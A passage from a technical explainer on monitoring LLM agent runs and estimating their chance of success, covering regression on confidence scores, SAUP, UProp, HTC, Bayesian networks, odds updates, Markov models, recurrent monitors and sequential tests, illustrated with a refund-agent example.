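The team labels each past run as a success or a failure, and software finds the values of b₀ to b₄ that make those outcomes most probable. Suppose the fitted values for the refund agent are −10, 6, 4, 3 and 1. Before step 8, the lowest confidence is 0.60, the mean is 0.917, the last is 0.97 and the trend is −0.02, so z is 0.16 and the success estimate is 0.54. If step 4 had scored 0.95 instead of 0.60, the estimate would be 0.92.

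Logistic regression with a single input is Platt scaling, which doesn't change how runs are ranked. Adding more inputs can change the ranking. Each input contributes to the total separately, so an interaction between two inputs has to be added as another input. For example, this input could equal the lowest score if the agent asked a question afterwards and 0 if it didn't. The output of a fixed rule, such as the product of the scores, can also be an input.

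*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the one-input version as a baseline, with average token probability over the run as the input. It leaves out the last step when that step only submits the finished work, because it then contains no part of the solution. A shop that scores finished refunds should leave out the message at step 10 for the same reason.

### SAUP: a weight for each step

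SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) weights individual steps instead of summaries. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine N steps as follows:

run uncertainty = √[ (1/N) × Σᵢ (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)² ]

Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, based on its token probabilities, and Wᵢ is its *situational weight*. Squaring makes large values count more than they would in a plain mean. If we use 1 minus the step confidence as the uncertainty, the first seven steps of the refund run score 0.15 with equal weights. Doubling the weight of step 4 raises the score to 0.30.

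The weights come from two distances in meaning, one between the user's question and what the agent has done, and the other between the agent's action and its result. A large distance suggests that the agent has strayed. A hidden Markov model turns these distances into weights. It assumes that the agent is in one of three states that can't be observed directly (on course, moderately off course or badly off course), and that each state tends to produce certain distances. People label the state of each step by hand to train the model.

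The tests used three models on HotpotQA, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts). The table gives the average AUROC over the three models.

| How the steps are weighted | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.742 | 0.617 | 0.645 |
| More weight on later steps | 0.753 | 0.628 | 0.681 |
| By the two distances alone | 0.754 | 0.634 | 0.790 |
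| By the trained model | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.793 |

Most of the improvement comes from the distances, which need no labelled runs. Training on hand labels raised the overall average only from 0.726 to 0.735. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the trained weights (0.778) did slightly worse than an unweighted geometric mean (0.785). Zhao and colleagues describe the labelling as slow, costly and prone to error.

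The formula can be applied to an unfinished run, but these results are for finished runs. Its output is a score rather than a probability. Scores modelled on SAUP also did poorly on τ²-bench.

### UProp: uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

A step can look certain only because an earlier step has already settled a doubtful question. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, therefore split the uncertainty of each step into two parts:

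H(step t) = H(step t | earlier steps) + I(step t ; earlier steps)

H is entropy, and I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the earlier steps reduces uncertainty about step t. The first part arises at step t itself, and the second is inherited from earlier steps.

Suppose the refund agent picks the 40-dollar pair 60% of the time and the 90-dollar pair otherwise. Once it has picked, the result of the price look-up at step 5 is certain, so step 5 adds no uncertainty of its own. But before the choice, the look-up could return either price, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Step 5 inherits all of that uncertainty from the choice.

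UProp needs no labels but a lot of sampling. By default it samples ten complete runs of the task and ten possible decisions at each step of each run, or about 1,000 decisions for a ten-step task. The more the alternatives at one step differ from the decision the agent took, the more uncertainty later steps inherit. After the first few steps, this inherited uncertainty made up most of the total.

Averaged over five models, UProp had an AUROC of 0.771 on operating-system tasks and 0.628 on StrategyQA. The best of seven existing measures, averaged over the steps, reached 0.748 and 0.593. When Duan and colleagues removed the inherited part on the operating-system tasks, the AUROC fell to 0.718. The inherited part's contribution may be closer to 0.02 than to the 0.05 this drop suggests, because the entropy measure that remains reached 0.748 as a plain average.

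Because it samples complete runs, UProp suits agents that can rehearse a task in a simulator.

### HTC: 48 features and a simple model

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) is close to the four-summary regression, with many more summaries. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run, in four groups:

- *Dynamics* (19 features) describe how confidence changes from step to step, such as the largest drop.
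- *Position* (14) describes the first and last steps.
- *Stability* (10) describes how much confidence varies within steps and how consistent this is over the run.
- *Structure* (5) covers the number of steps and their length in tokens.

The features are the inputs to a logistic regression. One version keeps all 48 features and keeps their weights small. A reduced version also pushes weak weights to zero, which removes those features. Training requires only a success or failure label for each run. Here a language model supplied the labels, and its labels matched those of human experts on 90–95% of a checked sample.

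The table gives the results of the reduced version. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, HLE contains expert questions at the limit of what models can answer, and GAIA contains assistant tasks that involve planning and several tools.

| Benchmark | Labelled runs | Features kept, on average | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 500 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
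| HotpotQA | 500 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| StrategyQA | 500 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | 500 | 14 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 448 | 23 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| HLE | 500 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| GAIA | 165 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

HTC improved ranking modestly over the best single confidence score. It raised AUROC by about 0.05 on SimpleQA (from 0.70), 0.06 on GPQA (from 0.65) and 0.02 on HLE (from 0.63).

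The improvement in calibration looks much larger, particularly on HLE, where the ECE fell from 0.44 for the best single score to 0.03. But that score was adjusted only by *temperature scaling*, which in its usual form moves estimates towards or away from 0.5 but cannot move them across it. If the agent is confident, the scaled estimates stay above 0.5 even if nearly every run fails. HTC's regression includes a constant, b₀, which can lower all the estimates at once. A regression on the single score alone would be a fairer comparison because it also has this constant.

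An ablation pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks. All 48 features together gave an AUROC of 0.843. Stability features alone gave 0.828, position 0.823, dynamics 0.794 and structure 0.783. The five structure features describe only the size of the run, yet their AUROC was only 0.06 below that of the full set. The pooled AUROC is also higher than that of any single benchmark in the table. Some benchmarks are much easier than others, so a model can rank pooled runs well partly by separating easy benchmarks from hard ones. A shop that pools simple refunds with difficult disputes can expect its AUROC to be inflated in the same way.

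Zhang and colleagues present the weights as a diagnosis of why runs fail. For GPQA, the most important features described the first and last steps, while for SimpleQA they were spread over several groups. The weights should be interpreted with care, because four of the 48 features are exact duplicates of others under different names, and the regression can divide the weight between two duplicates in any way. HTC also needs token probabilities, so it cannot be used with many closed models.

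### A network that names the weak stage

A reviewer who takes over a run also needs to know where to look. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty of each stage and of the whole run with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of events with probabilities that link them. The agent answers questions in three stages: a planner, an evaluator that judges the evidence, and a generator that writes the answer. For the first two, the monitor resamples the output ten times and measures how far the samples differ in meaning from the original. For the generator, it asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability it gives to "yes".

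The network joins the stages with a fixed rule and needs no labelled runs. Under this rule, the run fails if any stage fails, so the network reduces to the product rule when the stages are independent. The tests covered 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, and the table gives the AUROC.

| Benchmark and model | Planner | Evaluator | Generator | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
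| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

On StrategyQA, two uninformative stages pulled the whole network below the generator alone. The network also greatly overestimated the risk of failure there, with an ECE of 0.48 and 0.49. Donaldson and colleagues propose a *noisy-OR* rule as the remedy, with a learned weight w for each stage's uncertainty u:

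P(run fails) = 1 − (1 − w₁u₁) × (1 − w₂u₂) × (1 − w₃u₃)

With uncertainties of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 and all weights at 1, the risk of failure is 0.60. If past runs show that the second signal barely predicts failure and its weight drops to 0.2, the risk falls to 0.27. Nobody has yet tested this on an agent.

The network flags the stage with the highest uncertainty, but the study did not check whether that stage had caused the failure. The flag would be of little use on StrategyQA, where the planner and evaluator scores ranked runs no better than chance.

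Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, built a similar network for agents that model insurance risk. They used validation runs to convert each stage's token probabilities into a success probability, then ran each of three small models ten times on normal data and on 20 data sets with deliberate faults. The average workflow score hardly changed when the data was faulty. It stayed at 0.73 for one model, rose from 0.55 to 0.56 for another and fell from 0.60 to 0.58 for the third. The model with the highest score caught the fewest faults, 45% compared with 90% for the model that caught the most. Combining the stages differently can't recover information that the stage scores lack.

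### Using a learned rule during a run

Most of these results describe finished runs. Judging a run after it ends is good enough when the output can wait, as with a research answer or a code change that a reviewer checks before anyone uses it. It is too late for the refund agent, which sends the money at step 8.

| Method | Labels | Use on a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Four-summary regression | Outcome of each run | Yes, if the team fits it on prefixes |
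| SAUP | State of each step, by hand | Possible, but the results are for finished runs |
| UProp | None | No, it samples complete runs |
| HTC | Outcome of each run | No, it needs the finished run |
| Donaldson's network | None with the fixed rule | Partly, but its best signal comes after the answer |

To argue that HTC could work on prefixes, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible prediction never gets worse as more of the run becomes visible. But the proof assumes that the features of a longer prefix contain all the information in the features of a shorter one. Summaries such as "last score" don't meet this assumption, because each new step overwrites the old value. The proof also doesn't show how good an early prediction would be.

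The evidence on early prediction is mixed. Li and colleagues concluded that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks, but *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports confident predictions long before the end of a run. Its model, Precog-RM, uses the agent's actions and their results rather than its confidence. It converts each action and result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks whether a new run resembles earlier successes or earlier failures of the same task. Using it to stop training runs early cut computation by up to 47%, with little change in the trained agent's success rate. An agent's actions may reveal more early on than its confidence does, but Precog-RM also benefits from having seen other attempts at the same task.

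A team that wants a live estimate should fit the model on prefixes that end where the monitor has to decide. Otherwise, the final length leaks into the inputs. Suppose successful refunds take 10 steps and failed ones 16, and a model fitted on finished runs subtracts 0.3 from z for each step. At step 7, every live run looks shorter than a typical success. Its z is 0.9 higher than it would be at step 10, which raises an estimate from 0.70 to 0.85. Inputs such as "share of the run completed" or "reached the step limit" can also cause leaks. Comparing the model with the step-count baseline helps show whether it has learned anything beyond length.

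If the monitor makes an estimate at every step, each run supplies many prefixes. *EarlyEval* (2026) splits the data by task and keeps all prefixes of a run on the same side of the split, so the model is never tested on a run it has partly seen in training. It also gives each prefix of a run with T steps a weight of 1/(T + 1) to stop long runs from dominating.

The right label depends on what the team wants to estimate. Labelling each prefix with the run's final outcome, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, gives the success estimate. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead uses the first critical error that the agent never corrected to separate sound early prefixes from those already heading for failure. This makes the alarm more specific, but someone has to find that error in every failed run. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) tries to avoid this work by learning from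 outcome labels alone which turns contain evidence of failure. It combines the result with an ordinary prefix predictor, which reacts earlier but has lower peak accuracy.

### How many labelled runs are enough

The number of failures usually matters more than the number of runs. If 95% of refunds succeed, 500 labelled runs contain only 25 failures, which is a small number for fitting the five values in the four-summary regression and far too few for 48 features.

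On GAIA, with 165 runs, HTC did better with about five features than with all 48. The reduced version had an AUROC of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.233, compared with 0.62 and 0.265 for the full version. The full version's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for every run. On SimpleQA, Zhang and colleagues varied the data from 100 to 400 runs. At those sizes, HTC had lower average error than the neural networks and other complex models, and its results varied much less.

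A team can collect failures faster by labelling more of the runs it suspects failed, but it must then correct the model's constant, b₀. If it fits the model on 100 failures and 100 randomly chosen successes while 95% of real runs succeed, it should add ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, to b₀. The failures also need to be typical, because a model fitted only on obvious failures will miss the others.

Gill and colleagues tested far fewer labelled runs. On new tasks, Precog-RM with two successful and two failed runs matched or beat the best simpler model with eight of each. But Precog-RM had first trained on many other tasks, with 50 runs per task for each of three agent models. They also excluded every task on which all ten trial runs succeeded or all ten failed. The method suits an agent that repeats the same jobs, such as a nightly data check. A shop rarely has several attempts at one customer's request,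 and grouping similar requests would be an untested use.

Some labels can be collected automatically, but they may not measure the right thing. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) labelled 327,098 tool calls from 10,000 coding runs by whether the call finished without an error, and 84.7% did. By that standard, looking up the wrong headphones in the refund run counts as a success.

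### When the model, tools or tasks change

Ranking often transfers to a new task better than calibration does. Zhang and colleagues fitted the reduced HTC model on one benchmark and applied it to another without refitting.

| Fitted on → used on | ECE, transferred / refitted | AUROC, transferred / refitted |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
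| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.50 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 0.64 |

The model fitted on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one fitted on HLE, but its estimates were off by 0.50 on average because they reflected the success rate on much easier questions. With GPT-4.1, the ECE was above 0.3 in 16 of the 56 benchmark pairs, but the AUROC never fell below 0.5. A general model fitted on seven benchmarks and tested on GAIA had a lower ECE than one fitted on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14), but a worse AUROC (0.65 against 0.69) and a worse Brier score.

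If only the success rate has changed, the team can correct the estimates without refitting. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and

new odds = old odds × (new average odds / old average odds)

Suppose the shop fitted its model when 90% of refunds succeeded, and a harder mix of requests then lowers the rate to 70%. Correcting for the new rate changes an estimate of 0.90 to 0.70, and the refund run's 0.54 to 0.23. In the regression, the correction changes only b₀. It assumes that successful runs still look like earlier successes and failed runs like earlier failures.

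A new agent model can break that assumption. When Gill and colleagues trained Precog-RM on runs by one agent model and tested it on another's, the average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.86 on the same model. Training on runs by two other models raised the 0.80 to 0.84, so it helps to keep labelled runs from earlier models. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) measured losses of 0.05 to 0.15 between models on τ²-bench. Calibration needs a separate check. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that how well calibration carries over depends on the new agent, even within a single benchmark.

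Changes in what the tools return can do more damage. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) predicted failure from the first step of search tasks, with an AUROC of 0.80 in the setting used for fitting. The AUROC fell to 0.52 when the search results contained conflicting evidence, because later results could correct a bad start. Adjusting the constant can't repair a ranking this close to chance, so the team has to label new runs and refit.

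### When a learned rule is worth its labels

Outcome labels are the place to start because they are much quicker to collect than step labels. The shop can often check whether a refund was right by comparing the payment with the returned item, without reading the log. In SAUP, labelling steps by hand added only about 0.01 to the AUROC.

With only a handful of failures, a fixed rule is safer than a learned combination. With a few dozen, the team can turn that rule's score into a probability with a one-input regression. The other summaries are worth adding only if they improve the ranking on later runs not used in the fitting. A model on the scale of HTC needs hundreds of failures, or a stable task on which the team can reuse it for months.

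Adding a better signal may help more than learning how to combine the existing ones. For example, if most wrong refunds come from orders with two matching items, the system could count the matches before step 4. This check needs no training and catches the problem before the agent chooses.

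## Update one estimate after every step

A monitor can follow a live run by keeping a *state*, a compact summary of the run so far, and updating it after each step. It can then estimate the chance of success from the state at any moment, without recalculating from the whole log. The state may be a single number, a set of probabilities or the internal memory of a neural network.

### Adding evidence to the odds

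The single-number version works with the odds of success. Suppose 70% of the shop's past refund runs succeeded, so a new run starts with odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. The shop calls a step weak if its confidence is below 0.8. In labelled runs, 5% of the steps in good runs were weak, compared with 15% in bad runs. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is its frequency in good runs divided by its frequency in bad ones. It is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33 for a weak step and 0.95 / 0.85 = 1.12 for an ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, the monitor multiplies the odds by the ratio r of each new step, or equivalently adds logarithms:

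ln(odds after step t) = ln(prior odds) + ln r₁ + … + ln rₜ

| Refund run | Odds multiplied by | Odds | Success estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | – | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| After three ordinary steps | 1.40 | 3.26 | 0.77 |
| After the weak step 4 | 0.33 | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| After step 7, before the payment | 1.40 | 1.52 | 0.60 |
| After step 10 | 1.40 | 2.12 | 0.68 |

It takes about ten ordinary steps to cancel one weak one.

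In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) uses this update for a small language model that decides partway through an answer whether to hand over to a larger one. He stresses that the ratios have to come from labelled runs, not directly from a raw score such as entropy.

He also proves that a correct estimate does not rise or fall on average. When the estimate is 0.77, the next refund step has a 7% chance of being weak, which would lower it to 0.52, and a 93% chance of being ordinary, which would raise it to 0.78. The weighted average of the two is 0.77 again. If the shop's estimates rise on average during runs, its ratios are wrong.

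A second result is that the upper limit on the chance that the estimate is on the wrong side of a threshold shrinks by a constant factor per step. For the shop's weak-step signal, that factor is about 0.985, so ten steps reduce the limit by only 14%, and a tenfold reduction takes about 150 steps. A refund run is far too short for this signal alone to make the estimate reliable.

### When the estimate should recover

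Unlike the product, the running estimate can recover, here from 0.52 to 0.68. A recovery is justified when later steps provide evidence about the original doubt. Suppose the agent asks which headphones the customer meant, and a clear confirmation is ten times as common in good runs as in bad ones. If the customer clearly confirms, the estimate should rise from 0.52 to 0.92.

In the original run, nobody resolved the doubt. Steps 5 to 10 go smoothly whichever pair the agent picked, so they contain no evidence about the choice. The estimate rises anyway, because the shop calculated its ratios over all steps and all kinds of failure. With a threshold of 0.55, the monitor would raise the alarm at step 4 and drop it at step 6, shortly before the payment.

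The shop could prevent this by keeping the alarm on until a specific event, such as the customer's confirmation, clears it. It could also measure separate ratios for each type of step. Steps that merely carry out an earlier choice should then get a ratio close to 1 and leave the estimate almost unchanged.

### Signals that repeat each other

Adding the logarithms is correct only if the signals are independent once the outcome is known, an assumption that Shaikh calls an idealization. Suppose the agent looks at an ambiguous order three times and gets a weak score each time for the same reason. Each score divides the odds by 3, so the three together divide them by 27 and lower the estimate from 0.70 to 0.08. If the second and third scores only repeat the first, the odds should be divided by 3 just once, which lowers the estimate to 0.44.

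Long runs are prone to the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Forty ordinary steps in a row raise the estimate from 0.70 to 0.995, even if all forty scores are high only because the agent always sounds confident.

One remedy is to weaken each piece of evidence. *Belief at Risk* (2026) has a language model read each observation and give a probability for every possible hidden state, and uses an exponent below one to limit how far those probabilities move the estimate. An exponent of 1/3 makes three copies of a weak score count as one, but it does the same to three independent weak scores, so a team has to choose the exponent by checking the resulting estimates against labelled runs. A team could instead measure how often a weak step is followed by another, separately for good and bad runs, and update the estimate using the ratio of the two frequencies.

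### Hidden states that can change

So far, each run has been good or bad from the start. A *hidden Markov model* allows it to change along the way. The monitor can't observe whether the agent is on course, only the signals that each state tends to produce. After every step, it first allows for a possible change of state and then weighs the new signal. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) applies a two-state version to unfinished reasoning:

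new belief in state s ∝ P(signal | s) × Σ P(s′ → s) × old belief in s′

The sum covers both possible earlier states s′, and the monitor rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at each step, 5% of on-course refund runs go off course and the agent corrects 10% of off-course runs. A belief of 0.77 that the run is on course first falls to 0.75, and the weak step then lowers it to about 0.5.

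The repair rate controls how fast old evidence fades. Without new signals, the belief moves towards 0.10 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 0.67 and closes 15% of the remaining gap at each step. Once the shop has sent a payment that it can't reverse, the repair rate should be zero. Ordinary steps could then raise the belief only by making it more likely that the agent never slipped.

As with the product, the monitor must also multiply by the chance of finishing from each state. There is little evidence for this method in tool-using agents, and the SAUP-style scores that did poorly on τ²-bench also used a hidden Markov model.

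### A chain that ends in success or failure

If the states are visible in the log, a simpler model, an *absorbing Markov chain*, is enough. It has several working states and two end states, success and failure, which a run never leaves once it enters them. The table gives the probability of each next state in an invented chain for the refund agent.

| Current state | Gathering | Acting | Retrying | Success | Failure | Chance of final success |
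|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Acting | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Retrying | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.54 |

The last column follows from the others. From "acting", the agent succeeds at once with probability 0.7 or moves to "retrying" with probability 0.2, so its chance is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.81. Writing one such equation for each state and solving them together gives

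chances of success = (I − Q)⁻¹ R

where Q holds the probabilities of moving between working states, R holds the probabilities of succeeding at the next step, and I is the identity matrix. A live monitor only has to identify the current state and look up its chance.

The chain can also account for a step limit. With five steps left, the chance falls from 0.75 to 0.57 for an agent gathering facts and from 0.54 to 0.33 for one retrying. This catches runs that are about to reach the limit.

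However, the next state depends only on the current one, so the refund agent gets 0.81 when it prepares the payment, whether it asked about the headphones or guessed. To distinguish these cases, the shop would have to split the state into one for acting on a confirmed item and one for acting on a guess.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* builds such chains by grouping similar steps into states and counting the moves between them. It adds one to each count so that rare moves don't get a probability of zero. It then checks whether the predicted times to success match the real ones, and whether a model that also uses the previous state fits better. In 15 simulated sets of runs where the previous state mattered, the timing check detected no problem, but the second check rejected the simple chain every time.

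For seven simulated agent designs, Markov chains fitted on 200 runs predicted the success rate at each step limit to within 0.053 on 200 new runs. But a Markov chain had also generated those runs, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain and doesn't establish whether real agents behave like one.

### Recurrent neural monitors

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a small neural network that carries a short list of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in it. Software turns each step into a record of the action, tool, arguments, result and status. The network sorts the record into 16 or 32 learned event types, updates its memory and returns the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. Training needs only the outcomes of past runs as labels, and monitoring requires no language model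 calls.

They tested the monitor on logs from 39 models across WebArena (web tasks), τ²-bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench. They set the alarm threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs. Averaged over the warning periods, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Its first alarm came with 15–39% of the run left, compared with 3–12% for older methods. The refund agent needs an alarm with at least three of its ten steps left, so an alarm with 15% of the run left would be too late, but one with 39% left would be early enough.

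In one failed 20-step run, an agent tried to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. The alarm came at step 13, and the agent then kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's 2G network setting. An agent that succeeded at the same task began the same way but then checked that setting.

Predicting further ahead gave earlier alarms but didn't always catch more failures. A monitor trained to predict failure within three steps learns from prefixes that stop near the end of the run, where signs of trouble are clearer. A success estimate requires predicting eventual failure, so its monitor also learns from early prefixes, which may contain no such signs.

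The GRU's advantage over older methods seems to come mostly from the detailed step records rather than from recurrence. The strongest older method was an LSTM, also a recurrent network, but it received only each tool's name and whether the call worked. The GRU beat it by 12 to 22 percentage points in average precision, which measures how well a monitor ranks failing prefixes above others. A network that pooled the full step records without tracking their order did about as well as the GRU. Recurrence helped by 2.4 points on WebArena and 0.5 on SkillsBench, and hurt by 2.4 on τ²-bench and 1.8 on TerminalBench.

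Huang and colleagues also converted each network into a diagram averaging between 5 and 32 states, which kept about 91% of the network's average precision. A reviewer can follow a run through the diagram, and a team can attach rules to it. If a run breaks a rule, that stays on record even if later steps go smoothly. One rule required the agent to read something between any two changes. In one state, the overall failure risk was 0.14. The risk was 0.10 for runs that were following the rule and had just read something, and 0.31 for runs that had broken it. The refund shop could add a rule against paying before the customer has confirmed an ambiguous item.

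Transformer monitors reread the whole run so far instead of keeping a short memory of it. One example is AgentForesight, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to find the decisive error in runs by teams of agents.

Few studies directly compare neural monitors with fixed rules. Huang and colleagues did not test their monitor against multiplying the step confidences or taking the lowest one, and they have not measured how it performs on unseen tasks or agents.

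A monitor can't give early warning if the early signals are uninformative. Li and colleagues compared confidence at the last step of their deep-research runs with average confidence over the first 70% of the run, and found it was 15 percentage points higher when the answer was right and 6 points lower when it was wrong. They therefore recommend retrying finished runs that end with low confidence, rather than interrupting runs partway.

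*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that its graph-based measure most clearly outperforms other methods when only a small or moderate part of the run is visible. The two findings are compatible because a method can beat weak competitors early in a run and still predict poorly.

### Doubts that stay in the agent's context

An agent can also carry its uncertainty forward in words. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Spiral of Hallucination", in which an early mistake enters the context and the agent then treats it as fact in later steps. To counter this, the paper has the agent write a confidence score and a short explanation at every step and keep both in its context. At step 4, the refund agent might write "0.60: the order contains two pairs and the customer didn't say which". The note would still be in its context when it prepares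 the payment, and the agent could work out what to ask from the explanation, which it couldn't do from the score alone.

A second mechanism starts when confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1. The agent reconsiders the step three times, using its own explanation as a guide, then picks the action with the best combination of confidence and agreement. The table gives the results on ALFWorld and WebShop, with AUROC calculated from the lowest confidence in each run.

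| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld AUROC | WebShop success | WebShop AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 0.67 | 29.3% | 0.61 |
| Notes kept in context | 65.7% | 0.81 | 31.4% | 0.73 |
| Reconsidering only | 72.9% | 0.77 | 38.6% | 0.71 |
| Both | 74.3% | 0.79 | 42.9% | 0.76 |

Keeping the notes mostly improved the agent's confidence scores. On ALFWorld, it reduced the calibration error of the last step's confidence from 0.31 to 0.11. Most of the gain in the agent's success came instead from reconsidering doubtful steps.

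When agents reconsidered, their confidence often rose more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, because the agent convinced itself that a bad plan was good. Zhang and colleagues call this risk "Delusional Confirmation". A monitor should therefore record the agent's confidence both before and after it reconsiders.

In a separate test, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found no gain in success from keeping notes of confidence alone. Average success over five models and five benchmarks was 28.6% when agents stated their confidence without keeping it, and 27.8% when they kept it. GPT-5.1 remained overconfident on every benchmark with every method, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

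Confidence carried forward from earlier steps can still be a useful signal, but a team shouldn't add up the scores as if each were new evidence. If the latest score already reflects the agent's earlier doubts, adding the earlier scores would count the same doubts more than once.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

*Sequential tests* limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often the monitor looks.

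The classic example is Wald's test from the 1940s. It uses the same likelihood ratios as the odds update, but turned upside down so that evidence of failure raises the total. The total starts at 1, triples after a weak refund step and shrinks by a factor of 0.89 after an ordinary one. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the boundaries for a false-alarm rate α and a missed-failure rate β:

alarm if total ≥ (1 − β) / α,  clear if total ≤ β / (1 − α)

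With α at 10% and β at 20%, the boundaries are 8 and 0.22. Two weak steps at the start would raise the alarm. Clearing a run would take 14 ordinary steps in a row, so a ten-step refund can finish before either boundary is crossed.

Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, but only if the observations are independent and the team knows the correct ratios. *AgentAssay* applies it to repeated trials of an agent, which are more plausibly independent than the steps of one run. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) used it to decide when a debate between models could stop. In simulations, the test took 2.4 rounds on average and was right 98% of the time, compared with 6.8 rounds and 80% for a fixed threshold. But the simulations drew every round independently, and the fixed threshold was so high that the scores rarely reached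 it.

*E-processes* are a more flexible version. The total above behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the run will fail. In a good run the game is fair, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 1. A player in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever turning one dollar into ten. Likewise, if the monitor raises the alarm only when the total reaches 1 / α, at most a share α of good runs will trigger it, no matter how long they last.

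In the refund run, the total peaks at 2.15 after step 4, below the 10 needed for a 10% limit. To reach 10 at that step, the shop would need a stronger warning sign than the weak-step signal, one that is 14 times as common in bad runs as in good ones.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to agents whose step scores are correlated. It trains a classifier for each step to estimate how much more likely the whole sequence of scores so far is in a failed run than in a successful one, instead of multiplying one ratio per step. These estimates contain errors, so the 1 / α threshold no longer guarantees the limit. The method therefore sets the threshold using the highest estimate from each run in a separate set of successful runs. With the paper's settings, a 10% limit requires at least 49 of these runs; with fewer, the monitor never raises an alarm. New runs must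 also resemble the old ones.

They tested the method on tool-using agents and on step-by-step mathematics. The table gives the results for HotpotQA with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's score, used as it is | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, near-theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Critic's score, threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |
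| Estimated ratio, threshold from past runs | 31% | 78% |

Both methods that set their threshold from past runs stayed within the limit, but the simple score stayed much further below it. Its detection rate was therefore lower partly because its threshold was stricter than the limit required. A shop would also want a limit well below 40%. On mathematics problems with a 30% limit, Sadhuka and colleagues' method detected failures after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

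*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) instead found that a single threshold on the latest score was competitive with E-valuator and raised alarms earlier, on both mathematics problems and harmful conversations. This method, whose threshold is set from labelled examples, amounts to the lowest-confidence rule. With one of the two models that solved the mathematics problems, the version of E-valuator designed to keep false alarms within a set limit at any stopping time exceeded its limits of 5% and 10%.

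Part of the disagreement may come from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They counted only the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in the run looks slower. They didn't test tool-using agents either.

The single threshold is easier to set up because it doesn't need a classifier for each step or labelled runs of every length. It suits the refund agent, whose failures typically show up as one low score. The estimated ratio is more promising for agents whose failures show up as a series of slightly low scores, none of which would cross a threshold alone.

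## Test the estimate at each point in the run

A monitor that updates its estimate after every step may be accurate early in a run and badly wrong later. For the refund agent, accuracy matters most just before the payment at step 8. The procedure below follows the protocol of Lin and colleagues and requires only the final outcome of each run as a label.

1. Let the monitor record its estimates without acting on them. If it stops runs, it also determines which later steps the test can include.
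2. Choose the checkpoints in advance, such as every step, or steps 1, 4 and 7. The choice must not depend on the estimates.
3. Pair the estimate at each checkpoint with the final outcome of the run, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
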